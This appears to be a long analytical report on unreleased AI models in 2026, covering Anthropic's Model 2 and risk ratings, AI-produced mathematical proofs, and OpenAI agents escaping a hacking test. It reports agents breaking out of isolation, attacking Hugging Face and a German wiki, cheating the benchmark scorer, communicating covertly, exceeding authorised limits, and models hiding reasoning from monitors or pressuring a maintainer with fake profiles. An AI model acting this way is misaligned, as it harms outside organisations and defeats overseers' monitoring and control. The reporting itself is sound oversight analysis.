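The restrictions fit the safety explanation much better. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that if Anthropic had sold the model to anyone with a credit card, attackers could have found unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. He was taking Anthropic's word for this, because Anthropic had publicly identified many bugs and the large firms in Project Glasswing would soon have found out if the claim was false. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes two skills, finding a weakness and turning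 it into a working attack. Attackers need both, but defenders can do a lot with the first alone.

Anthropic found that June's Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than April's Mythos Preview, and far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as building working attacks. It also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups trying to make biological or chemical weapons. According to rud.is, Anthropic held back general release until the Fable 5 safeguards were ready. Those safeguards therefore probably made the June sale possible.

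The evidence about competition is weaker. Competition usually pushes a lab to release sooner, and The Decoder reported in March that OpenAI had finished the first stage of training a major new model. If Naam's comparison is right, Anthropic was only slightly ahead and had little to gain commercially by waiting. The Decoder also expected both companies to time their releases around their planned stock market listings, but offered no evidence that this delayed Mythos. A lab might also withhold a model for fear that selling it would help competitors copy it, but the leaked drafts, as The Decoder describes them, don't give this as a reason.

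Safety concerns therefore explain most of the restriction, and cost probably explains some of the delay before June. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the 105 days was due to each, because the company could work on safeguards and efficiency at the same time.

Anthropic was concerned about misuse by outsiders and limited their access to Mythos Preview, but said in its April risk assessment that it was using the model heavily in-house. It rated the risk that the model would cause serious harm by acting on its own as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Limiting outside access does not remove this risk, which comes partly from what the model might do inside the company.

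### Model 2

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 on 14 August in its second *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses catastrophic risks from its models. It had published the first in February under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing such risks. The second report covers the period up to 15 July, so Anthropic had Model 2 for at least 30 days before disclosing it. Between those dates, Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5, which the report doesn't cover.

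*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, another LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic as saying that Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others, and "overall slightly more capable". Anthropic noticed an improvement on many internal tasks, but a smaller one than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* mentions another unreleased model, Model 1, which was broadly similar to the Mythos models and which Anthropic didn't expect to deploy widely, even in-house.

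The next table gives scores on AECI and on CoBench, which tests models on research and development tasks from Anthropic's work. The AECI scores come from a social media post repeated in 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), but Mowshowitz gives the same 1.5-point difference between Mythos 5 and Model 2.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Model 2 | Anthropic's researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
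| AECI | 158.91 | 161.29 | 162.79 | No score |
| CoBench | 54.8% | 50.3% | 62.8% | 85% |

(The LessWrong reading of Anthropic's April graph put Mythos Preview at about 161. Either that reading was too high or Anthropic has since recalculated the index, so scores from the two dates shouldn't be mixed.)

Model 2 is barely ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, but on CoBench it closes about a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't train Model 2 in a wide range of general skills because it meant the model for internal work. If so, a general index such as AECI understates how useful the model is to the company. But CoBench may be noisy, because Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points lower on it than Mythos Preview despite scoring higher on AECI. Compared with Mythos Preview, Model 2 gained 8 points on CoBench and closed about a quarter of the gap to the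 researchers.

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests many exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, says the people responsible thought the model too powerful to release, but nothing Anthropic told Axios supports this. Mowshowitz suggests possible reasons, including that the model was too specialised, too dangerous or likely to help competitors.

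The company's explanation is the most plausible, though only Anthropic knows its real reasons. Mythos 5 was nearly as capable as Model 2, and Anthropic was already offering it to invited organisations and selling the same model to the public as Fable 5. Releasing Model 2 would have meant more testing, new safeguards and another model to serve, for a small improvement. Any lab that trains many versions will usually have one that is a little better than its products. A small lead of a month is less alarming than headlines about a secret weapon suggest.

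Xataka reports that Anthropic didn't run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it had no plans to release it. Anthropic reviewed the model before staff began using it, and found its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) no worse than that of Mythos 5. Anthropic publishes a system card each time it releases a model, so an internal model may never get one.

A lab can reasonably skip some tests for an internal model. Its staff are unlikely to ask the model for help with bank fraud, for example, so reliable refusals matter less. But tests of what a model can do, and of whether it behaves differently when given signs that nobody is monitoring it, matter at least as much in-house, where agents may work on the lab's own code and the training of later models. If a lab runs its full set of tests only for release, it could rely heavily on an internal model that it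 has tested less than its products.

### Why the risk rating rose

In the August assessment, Anthropic raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". The rating covers the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems would use them in ways that make catastrophe more likely, for example by sabotaging safety research or escaping from the company's control. Model 2 was one of the two main models in the assessment, but Anthropic attributed the higher rating to its increased uncertainty after recent incidents in tests of hacking ability, not to Model 2.

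Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar says that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its environment was real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. A separate letter from Casar's office describes a test by AISI in which an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project.

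These incidents matter because Anthropic's case for a low rating depends on noticing when a model misbehaves. The assessment sorts misalignment into kinds. Some is already known, some could be unknown but present in most situations, and some could be unknown and appear only in particular circumstances. For each kind, Anthropic reasons that

risk = chance that it exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards would fail to prevent

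and then adds up the results. It argues that at least one of the three factors is low for each kind. Much of the argument rests on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's monitoring. If that claim is true, the fact that Anthropic hasn't seen a model plotting against it is good evidence that none is. If it's false, the same fact proves little. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would then fail too.

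Doubt alone can change such a rating. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected harm is 1 unit if the claim about covert capabilities is true and 50 units if it is false. The average is about 3.5 units with a 5% chance that the claim is false and 5.9 units with a 10% chance, even though nobody has caught a model doing anything worse. Anthropic's reasoning had this form. Its separate claims still implied a very low risk, according to Mowshowitz, and it chose "low" as a precaution.

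Anthropic also relied on its experience with earlier models, which it had trained in similar ways and in which it had found no severe, widespread misalignment. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic depended on it more for Model 2 than it would for a product, because it had run fewer tests on Model 2 itself. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds many of the arguments hand-wavy. Mowshowitz agrees with the "low" rating but doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem, given how long it had missed the incidents in its own tests.

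The summary of the June system card first rated the new model's alignment risk as "low", and on 25 June Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the main text. Anthropic did not yet know that models had already attacked at least one real organisation, so the rating did not account for this.

The misalignment rating wasn't the only one to change. Rud.is reports that Anthropic also raised its rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons, because it had discovered a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months. According to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models in that time without the filters. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements. (Axios quotes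 this loss of confidence as if it were about Model 2, but the fuller accounts tie it to automated research.)

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its flagship model, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI reportedly still meant to use the model in further training.

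Anthropic says Model 2 was never a product and passed a review before staff began using it. GPT-6.1 Astra was going to be a product until tests found a problem. That problem is at least as serious inside a lab, where an agent that exceeds its authority can do more damage with access to code and computers than it could in a customer's spreadsheet. Using the model for further training adds another risk, because Anthropic lists poisoning the training data of later models as one way a misaligned model could cause lasting harm.

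How serious this is depends on what OpenAI wanted the model to do. Having it write practice problems in a sealed environment, with another system checking them, is much safer than letting it launch training runs. A lab can also learn a lot by studying a model that fails a test. GPT-6.2 succeeded GPT-6 Astra, which suggests OpenAI moved on to a later version instead of repairing and selling 6.1.

### The debate over internal-only models

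*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their products. Its sources, more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates, said that the companies were struggling to make these models safe enough for the public and that many employees no longer believed it could be done. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only in-house, or to stop training new ones altogether. Some thought the problems could be fixed.

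According to these sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. That would directly undermine the claim about covert capabilities that Anthropic's August rating depended on. The sources also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

Mills gives no test scores for these models, and no names that would link the claims to a particular system. With so many sources, the debate is unlikely to be invented, but employees who are worried about safety may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the article could overstate how common their view is. Mills also doesn't quantify "far more powerful". In August, Anthropic's best internal model was only slightly better than Mythos 5, so if both accounts are right, the gap grew a lot in the autumn. OpenAI's perplexity figures from the same month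 also point to an internal model ahead of its products, but they don't show how far ahead it is at useful work.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. In the replies Axios quotes, neither spokesperson disputes that the companies have much stronger models in-house.

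Anthropic had already given a reason for this view in its August assessment. It judged catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely when outsiders use its models than when it uses them itself, because outsiders use them less and for more conservative purposes. An internal-only policy would keep dangerous tools away from criminals but would not remove what Anthropic considers the larger source of misalignment risk.

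Such a policy would also make it harder for outsiders to know what the models can do. Mills describes a compromise in which labs would keep their best models to themselves and offer the results through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers could then judge the results but not test the model that produced them. Results are easiest to judge in mathematics, because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model.

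## Proofs from unreleased models in 2026

Between May and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced solutions to several open mathematical problems, most of them produced by models that customers couldn't use. Outsiders could often check the proofs within days, but they couldn't repeat the work. They have to rely on what each company disclosed to judge how much the model, the budget and the people involved each contributed.

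### Two thirds of the zeros

The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers, and the points where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all of these zeros, except a well-understood set called the trivial zeros, have a real part of one half and so lie on a single vertical line.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. By 2026 mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. In August Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised this minimum to 67.2%. The result does not show whether the remaining zeros are on the line, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve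 math’s hardest problem* pointed out that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's proofs. His messages were mostly encouragement. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Afterwards, two Anthropic mathematicians validated the paper, two outside experts examined it at short notice, and Claude and another employee wrote the proof in Lean.

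The argument starts from a formula that André Weil devised, which mathematicians can compute from the primes and which is positive in some directions and negative in others. Each zero on the line gives it one positive direction. Zeros off the line come in mirrored pairs, and each pair gives it one positive direction and one negative. If there are N zeros and P positive directions, then, leaving aside repeated zeros,

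zeros on the line ≥ 2P − N

One subagent argued that P is at least three quarters of N, which puts at least half the zeros on the line. According to Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, Claude's own account of the work, Sumner then wrote "Push it to 2/3", and another subagent found a sharper inequality that reached this target. Claude's *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* gives the full statement of the final theorem, which also covers repeated zeros. So Sumner contributed no mathematics, but he decided when to go on and once set the target.

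Anthropic disclosed more about this run than either company did about any other. It published the paper, the Lean code and transcripts of the agents' work. *How the one-half result was found* (2026), the transcript of one subagent's three and a half hours of work, leaves out the model's private reasoning. Anthropic didn't name the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it was Model 2, which the company disclosed the same month.

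The budget of 31 million output tokens would cost about $2,500 at $80 per million, the o3-pro price that ARC Prize uses. The text that the agents read would add to the total, but many customers could still have paid it. They couldn't buy the model, though nobody has reported giving a model on sale the same task and budget.

### Navier–Stokes with 10,000 agents

OpenAI had also been getting results from unreleased models on small budgets. In May one of them disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points. At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from a version of GPT-6 Astra that was a month away from release. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000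 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Willison (2026) read this as up to $2,000 for each problem, and noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

The proofs also relied more on earlier work than OpenAI's announcement suggested. Scientific American reported that experts who read the proofs closely said two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

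OpenAI's next result used a far larger budget. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Millennium problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), released on 8 September, announced a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and a vortex spirals inward, shrinking and speeding up while its total energy stays finite. This settles versions C and D of the official problem, which require a proof that smoothness can fail.

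OpenAI said the model, which it had been training only since 28 August, was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". On 1 September the company heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once. It had written roughly 130 billion tokens when it found the proof, about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. All the attempts together used about 300 billion tokens.

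The Navier–Stokes group used 130 billion tokens, about 4,200 times the output of Claude's zeta run. At the same $80 per million tokens, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $10 million and the whole effort $24 million. The 130 billion tokens average 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents, less than half the zeta run's total, so most of the increase came from running more agents.

OpenAI's staff made decisions throughout the work. They gave the proof and disproof versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations (Navier–Stokes without viscosity) in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights, shared these with the other groups, and switched to a further-trained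 version of the model partway through. These decisions put most of the computing on the most promising problem and did not require knowing how to solve it.

The result doesn't show how much the budget mattered. The Euler solution took about 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would come to 880,000. The model might have settled Navier–Stokes with a tenth of that, or Astra might have done it with ten times as much. OpenAI published neither comparison.

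The case does show how quickly a lab can act. OpenAI started the work on the day it heard a rumour, and few customers could have obtained that much computing power within a week at any price. The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem, one that includes an outside force. OpenAI recognised their priority on that version and said that neither its staff nor its agents had seen their work, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

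The prominent mathematician Terence Tao saw lasting harm. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that even a rumour can now set off a massive AI effort on a problem before the original researchers have finished, which gives them a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that mathematicians now use Lean proofs as time stamps to claim theorems before writing them up in a form people can follow.

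### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) identifies it as the model behind the Navier–Stokes result. (The newsletter Understanding AI counts 706 results.) According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which subscribers can already use.

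If that figure covers only the successes, and each failure took as long, the evaluation used about 32 hours of such computing for each published family. Some individuals could afford even that. The model therefore seems to have mattered much more than the budget for most of these results, although part of the achievement was posing 4,000 problems, which no customer is known to have done. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so 372 out of 4,000 is not the model's success rate.

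OpenAI disclosed estimates of the computing used, the number of problems it had tried and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it didn't publish its prompts or name the model. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged that those without them could contain errors. It had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study, which did not endorse the results. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) quotes the advisers as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion".

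Customers using an ordinary product could also solve some open problems. A few days earlier, Meta had said that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians write six papers that settled five open problems, and that they had used it in a regular chat window. Those mathematicians were co-authors, so they contributed more than OpenAI's staff did in most of the October results.

### What Lean verified and what people still don't understand

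On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. The proof also covers the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) repeats an AP report that Alpöge made the discovery late on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, because the company was about to go public. He published the day after trading began, so the result stayed inside the company for about five days.

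A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared full confidence in the proof. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics in Lean.) They had checked four things:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file of raw proof steps.
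3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The steps are valid. Lean's own checker and several others, some of them in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Any remaining error would have to be shared by all of these checkers.

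On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. By the next day it had passed Rubinstein's checks, which included running it through six different checkers.

People have verified the proof much more thoroughly than they understand it. Alpöge wrote that he was publishing a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admitted to a limited grasp of higher-rank automorphic forms, one of the subjects the proof draws on. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with help from three AI systems. Its second version, a 265-page draft from 22 November, shows that the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further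 statements without proving any of them outright. The Lean code establishes the result, but the guide still lacks a proof of the central part that a mathematician could read from start to finish.

International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the Clay Institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication and won general acceptance, and at least two more years have passed. Alpöge's proof therefore can't qualify before late 2028. A rival proof by Alessandro Masullo of Stanford, who says he worked on it for 12 years without AI, was still an unfinished draft of more than 900 pages in late November.

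### Model, budget and expert

Alpöge doesn't say in his note which version of Claude he used. He works at Anthropic, which had used an unreleased model for the zeta result in August, so he probably had access to one too. But Anthropic was also selling strong models by then, and he could have used one for part of the work.

Alpöge chose the line of attack, according to the note quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He saw a way to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks. He credits Claude with leaps he hadn't expected in the later stages, including chaining together about √X theta lifts, where X is the length of the sum over primes under study. Theta lifts are operations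 that carry information from one kind of symmetric function to another. He hadn't mastered some of the mathematics himself, which supports his account that Claude did much of the work towards the end.

The first entry in the timeline is a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, the day it released the 722 manuscripts. If Alpöge built on that result, Anthropic's most famous result depended partly on work that OpenAI, a competitor, had disclosed.

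The two attempts on the hypothesis differed in several ways that could explain the outcome. In August, a non-mathematician encouraged an unreleased Claude for a few days, and it used 31 million tokens without proving the hypothesis. By November, an expert, Alpöge, had steered Claude for six weeks with a bigger budget and probably a newer model, after OpenAI had published a relevant idea. To separate the causes, Anthropic could give the November model the same budget without Alpöge, or have him lead a model that was on sale in August, but it hasn't reported either test. Alpöge's main contribution was probably choosing the route, because Claude's 650 ideas and the subagents' dozens of attempts had failed to find one.

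The amount of computing used for the proof is undisclosed. On the day of the announcement, Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argued that Alpöge had glossed over the enormous resources the proof must have taken. The blogger had spent $1,300 on subscriptions and extra usage for a much smaller result of his own, and guessed that Alpöge had used at least 1,000 times as much computing. The guess rests on one project, but the size of the published files allows a rough check.

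The Lean archive holds about 239 million bytes. At three or four bytes per token, writing it out once would take 60 to 80 million tokens. Alpöge also said that the work had produced more than 250,000 pages, which would add about 125 million tokens at 500 tokens a page. The table shows the cost under several assumptions, at $80 per million tokens.

| Assumption about the Riemann work | Output tokens | Cost |
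|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote the Lean files once, with no drafts or failures | 60 to 80 million | $4,800 to $6,400 |
| Claude wrote the Lean files and the pages once | About 200 million | About $16,000 |
| Claude wrote ten tokens for every one that Alpöge kept | About 2 billion | About $160,000 |
| Grey Enlightenment's guess | Not given | At least $1.3 million |
| The work took as much as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | 130 billion | $10.4 million |

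Two monthly payments of $200 would buy 5 million tokens at that price. A subscription may include more than its fee would buy through the API, and a program may have generated some of the Lean code without using tokens, so the first row is barely possible on a plan. But that row assumes that nothing failed. The zeta run used 31 million tokens to produce a paper of a few dozen pages, so Alpöge's actual project almost certainly didn't fit into a $200 plan.

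It's much less certain that nobody could ever have done it on a subscription. The 76,000-line version shows that a proof could be much shorter than the original, and a subscriber could afford to have a model write that many lines. But Sernau's group only had to shorten a complete proof, while a subscriber would have had to find the argument first. If the model was unreleased, no plan would have been enough at any price. If Alpöge's choice of route was essential, a subscriber would also have needed his knowledge of number theory. So the blogger's conclusion is probably right, but a lack of computing power may not be the main reason.

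### Why proofs suit large budgets

Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Lean checks proofs automatically, so when thousands of a lab's agents fail, they waste only computing. Without Lean, the 722 manuscripts and the Riemann proof would be worth far less, because no group of referees could read so much mathematics in a few weeks.

Lean can also check a proof piece by piece. In the earlier ten-step problem, where a model gets each step right half the time, the model needs about 709 attempts if it can check only the finished answer. If it can check each step, it needs two tries per step on average, or 20 in total. With 1,000 steps, no realistic budget would be enough to check only complete attempts, while checking each step would take about 2,000 tries. A proof that spans 175,187 files is practical only with step-by-step checking. Different agents can also work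 on different steps at the same time, so a lab with 10,000 agents can use them all.

This calculation assumes that the model already knows which steps it needs. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it helps, and Alpöge guided the choice of lemmas. In the zeta run, Claude's coordinating agent partly substituted for this guidance by telling the other agents to test their ideas on functions that resemble zeta but for which the hypothesis is known to be false. An argument that would prove the hypothesis for one of those functions must contain a mistake, so an agent can discard it quickly. About half of the subagents worked on attempts that failed or that the paper didn't use, and only two contributed the core ideas.

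AI referees were a weaker check than Lean. They found a real gap in the first proof and proposed a repair, but after the improvement to two thirds, one referee gave the overall claim only about a 40% chance of being right. The claim was correct, and a Lean check would have removed the doubt, but a lab that relied on this referee might have discarded it.

Opinions differ on how far the success extends beyond mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as arguing that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability needed for the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Since coding is also easy to test, the two views differ mostly on how many other valuable tasks have a good test.

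Tests in AI research are more expensive and less conclusive than checking a proof in Lean. A lab can train a small model with a proposed change and measure whether it does better, but each test uses chips, the results vary by chance, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. If agents try 1,000 changes that have no effect, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best change will look about 3.2 points better than no change. The lab can catch this by retesting the best few, but for changes that matter only at full scale, each test could cost as much as training a frontier model. Large inference budgets should therefore help most with the parts of AI research where a lab can measure results cheaply, such as making existing software run faster.

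Other tasks have no such test. An agent can write 1,000 plans for a company's strategy or a new field of research, but someone has to judge them. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, and the reader might still pick the wrong one.

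## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and what outsiders learned when

In July 2026, during a large internal run, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to turn that weakness into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 1,200 agents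 that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many agents had tasks they couldn't complete. The benchmark's creators estimate that no attack of the required kind works on 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents assigned these programs looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers, but they assumed a scoring model would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scoring model, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

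About 95% of the attackers ran on the internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the internal model was similar in scale to Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. So the run combined a model gap with a very large budget, and the agents improvised part of the harness. As in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, where teams with a forum beat lone agents, the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

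In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that adding the harness and instructions from its Codex product could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of its previous level. If that holds up, customers can learn little from using a model about how it will behave in a lab's own tests.

The agents gained administrator-level access to one cluster of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to a statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the customer content they reached consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The damage was small because the agents' aims were limited, and they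 could have done much more with the access they had.

### Who noticed first

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service | 6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | 4 before |
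| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face began | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut the agents off | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs | 46 |

Hugging Face was the first to recognise the attack. It contained the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know whose agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. It didn't mention that the agents might be running on an unreleased model in a lab's own test.

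Hugging Face's investigators also had weaker tools than the attacker. They first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Those models had safety filters, which OpenAI's agents did not, and the filters blocked the work because it involved real attack code. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered its own connection to the break-in only after 19 July, when a security alert led it to agents attacking its own network. The files those agents had left included Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI might have taken longer to realise that it was responsible if the agents had not attacked its network.

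But OpenAI had the earliest evidence that something was wrong. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. After the alert on 27 June, the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July they found a much more serious breach, took the affected service offline and removed the agents' access. The tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warnings.

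The 14 days between the June alert and the attack, when OpenAI could still have prevented it, therefore matter more than the five days between the two companies' disclosures.

Outsiders also had to wait for a clear description of the model. On 21 July, OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models, including Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Readers would reasonably have taken "pre-release" to mean that the model was on its way to customers. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, was then among those calling for far more detail, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. By 26 August, OpenAI was calling the model a research prototype not intended for release.

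### The German wiki and the Medicare portal

Hugging Face's disclosure led other people to look for stray agents. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, found that OpenAI agents had also taken over DSEwiki, an almost abandoned German site for programmers. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents seem to have been working on timed web research tasks, and that they used the wiki to leave one another answers. A moderator began deleting the posts on 2 June. The agents responded by making backup copies, and in the week from 16 June they made about 13,000 edits.

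OpenAI didn't disclose any of this until Reuters reported it on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards. Officials at the company had known for weeks, according to the Reuters journalist Raphael Satter. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, but its statement didn't give the date it found out.

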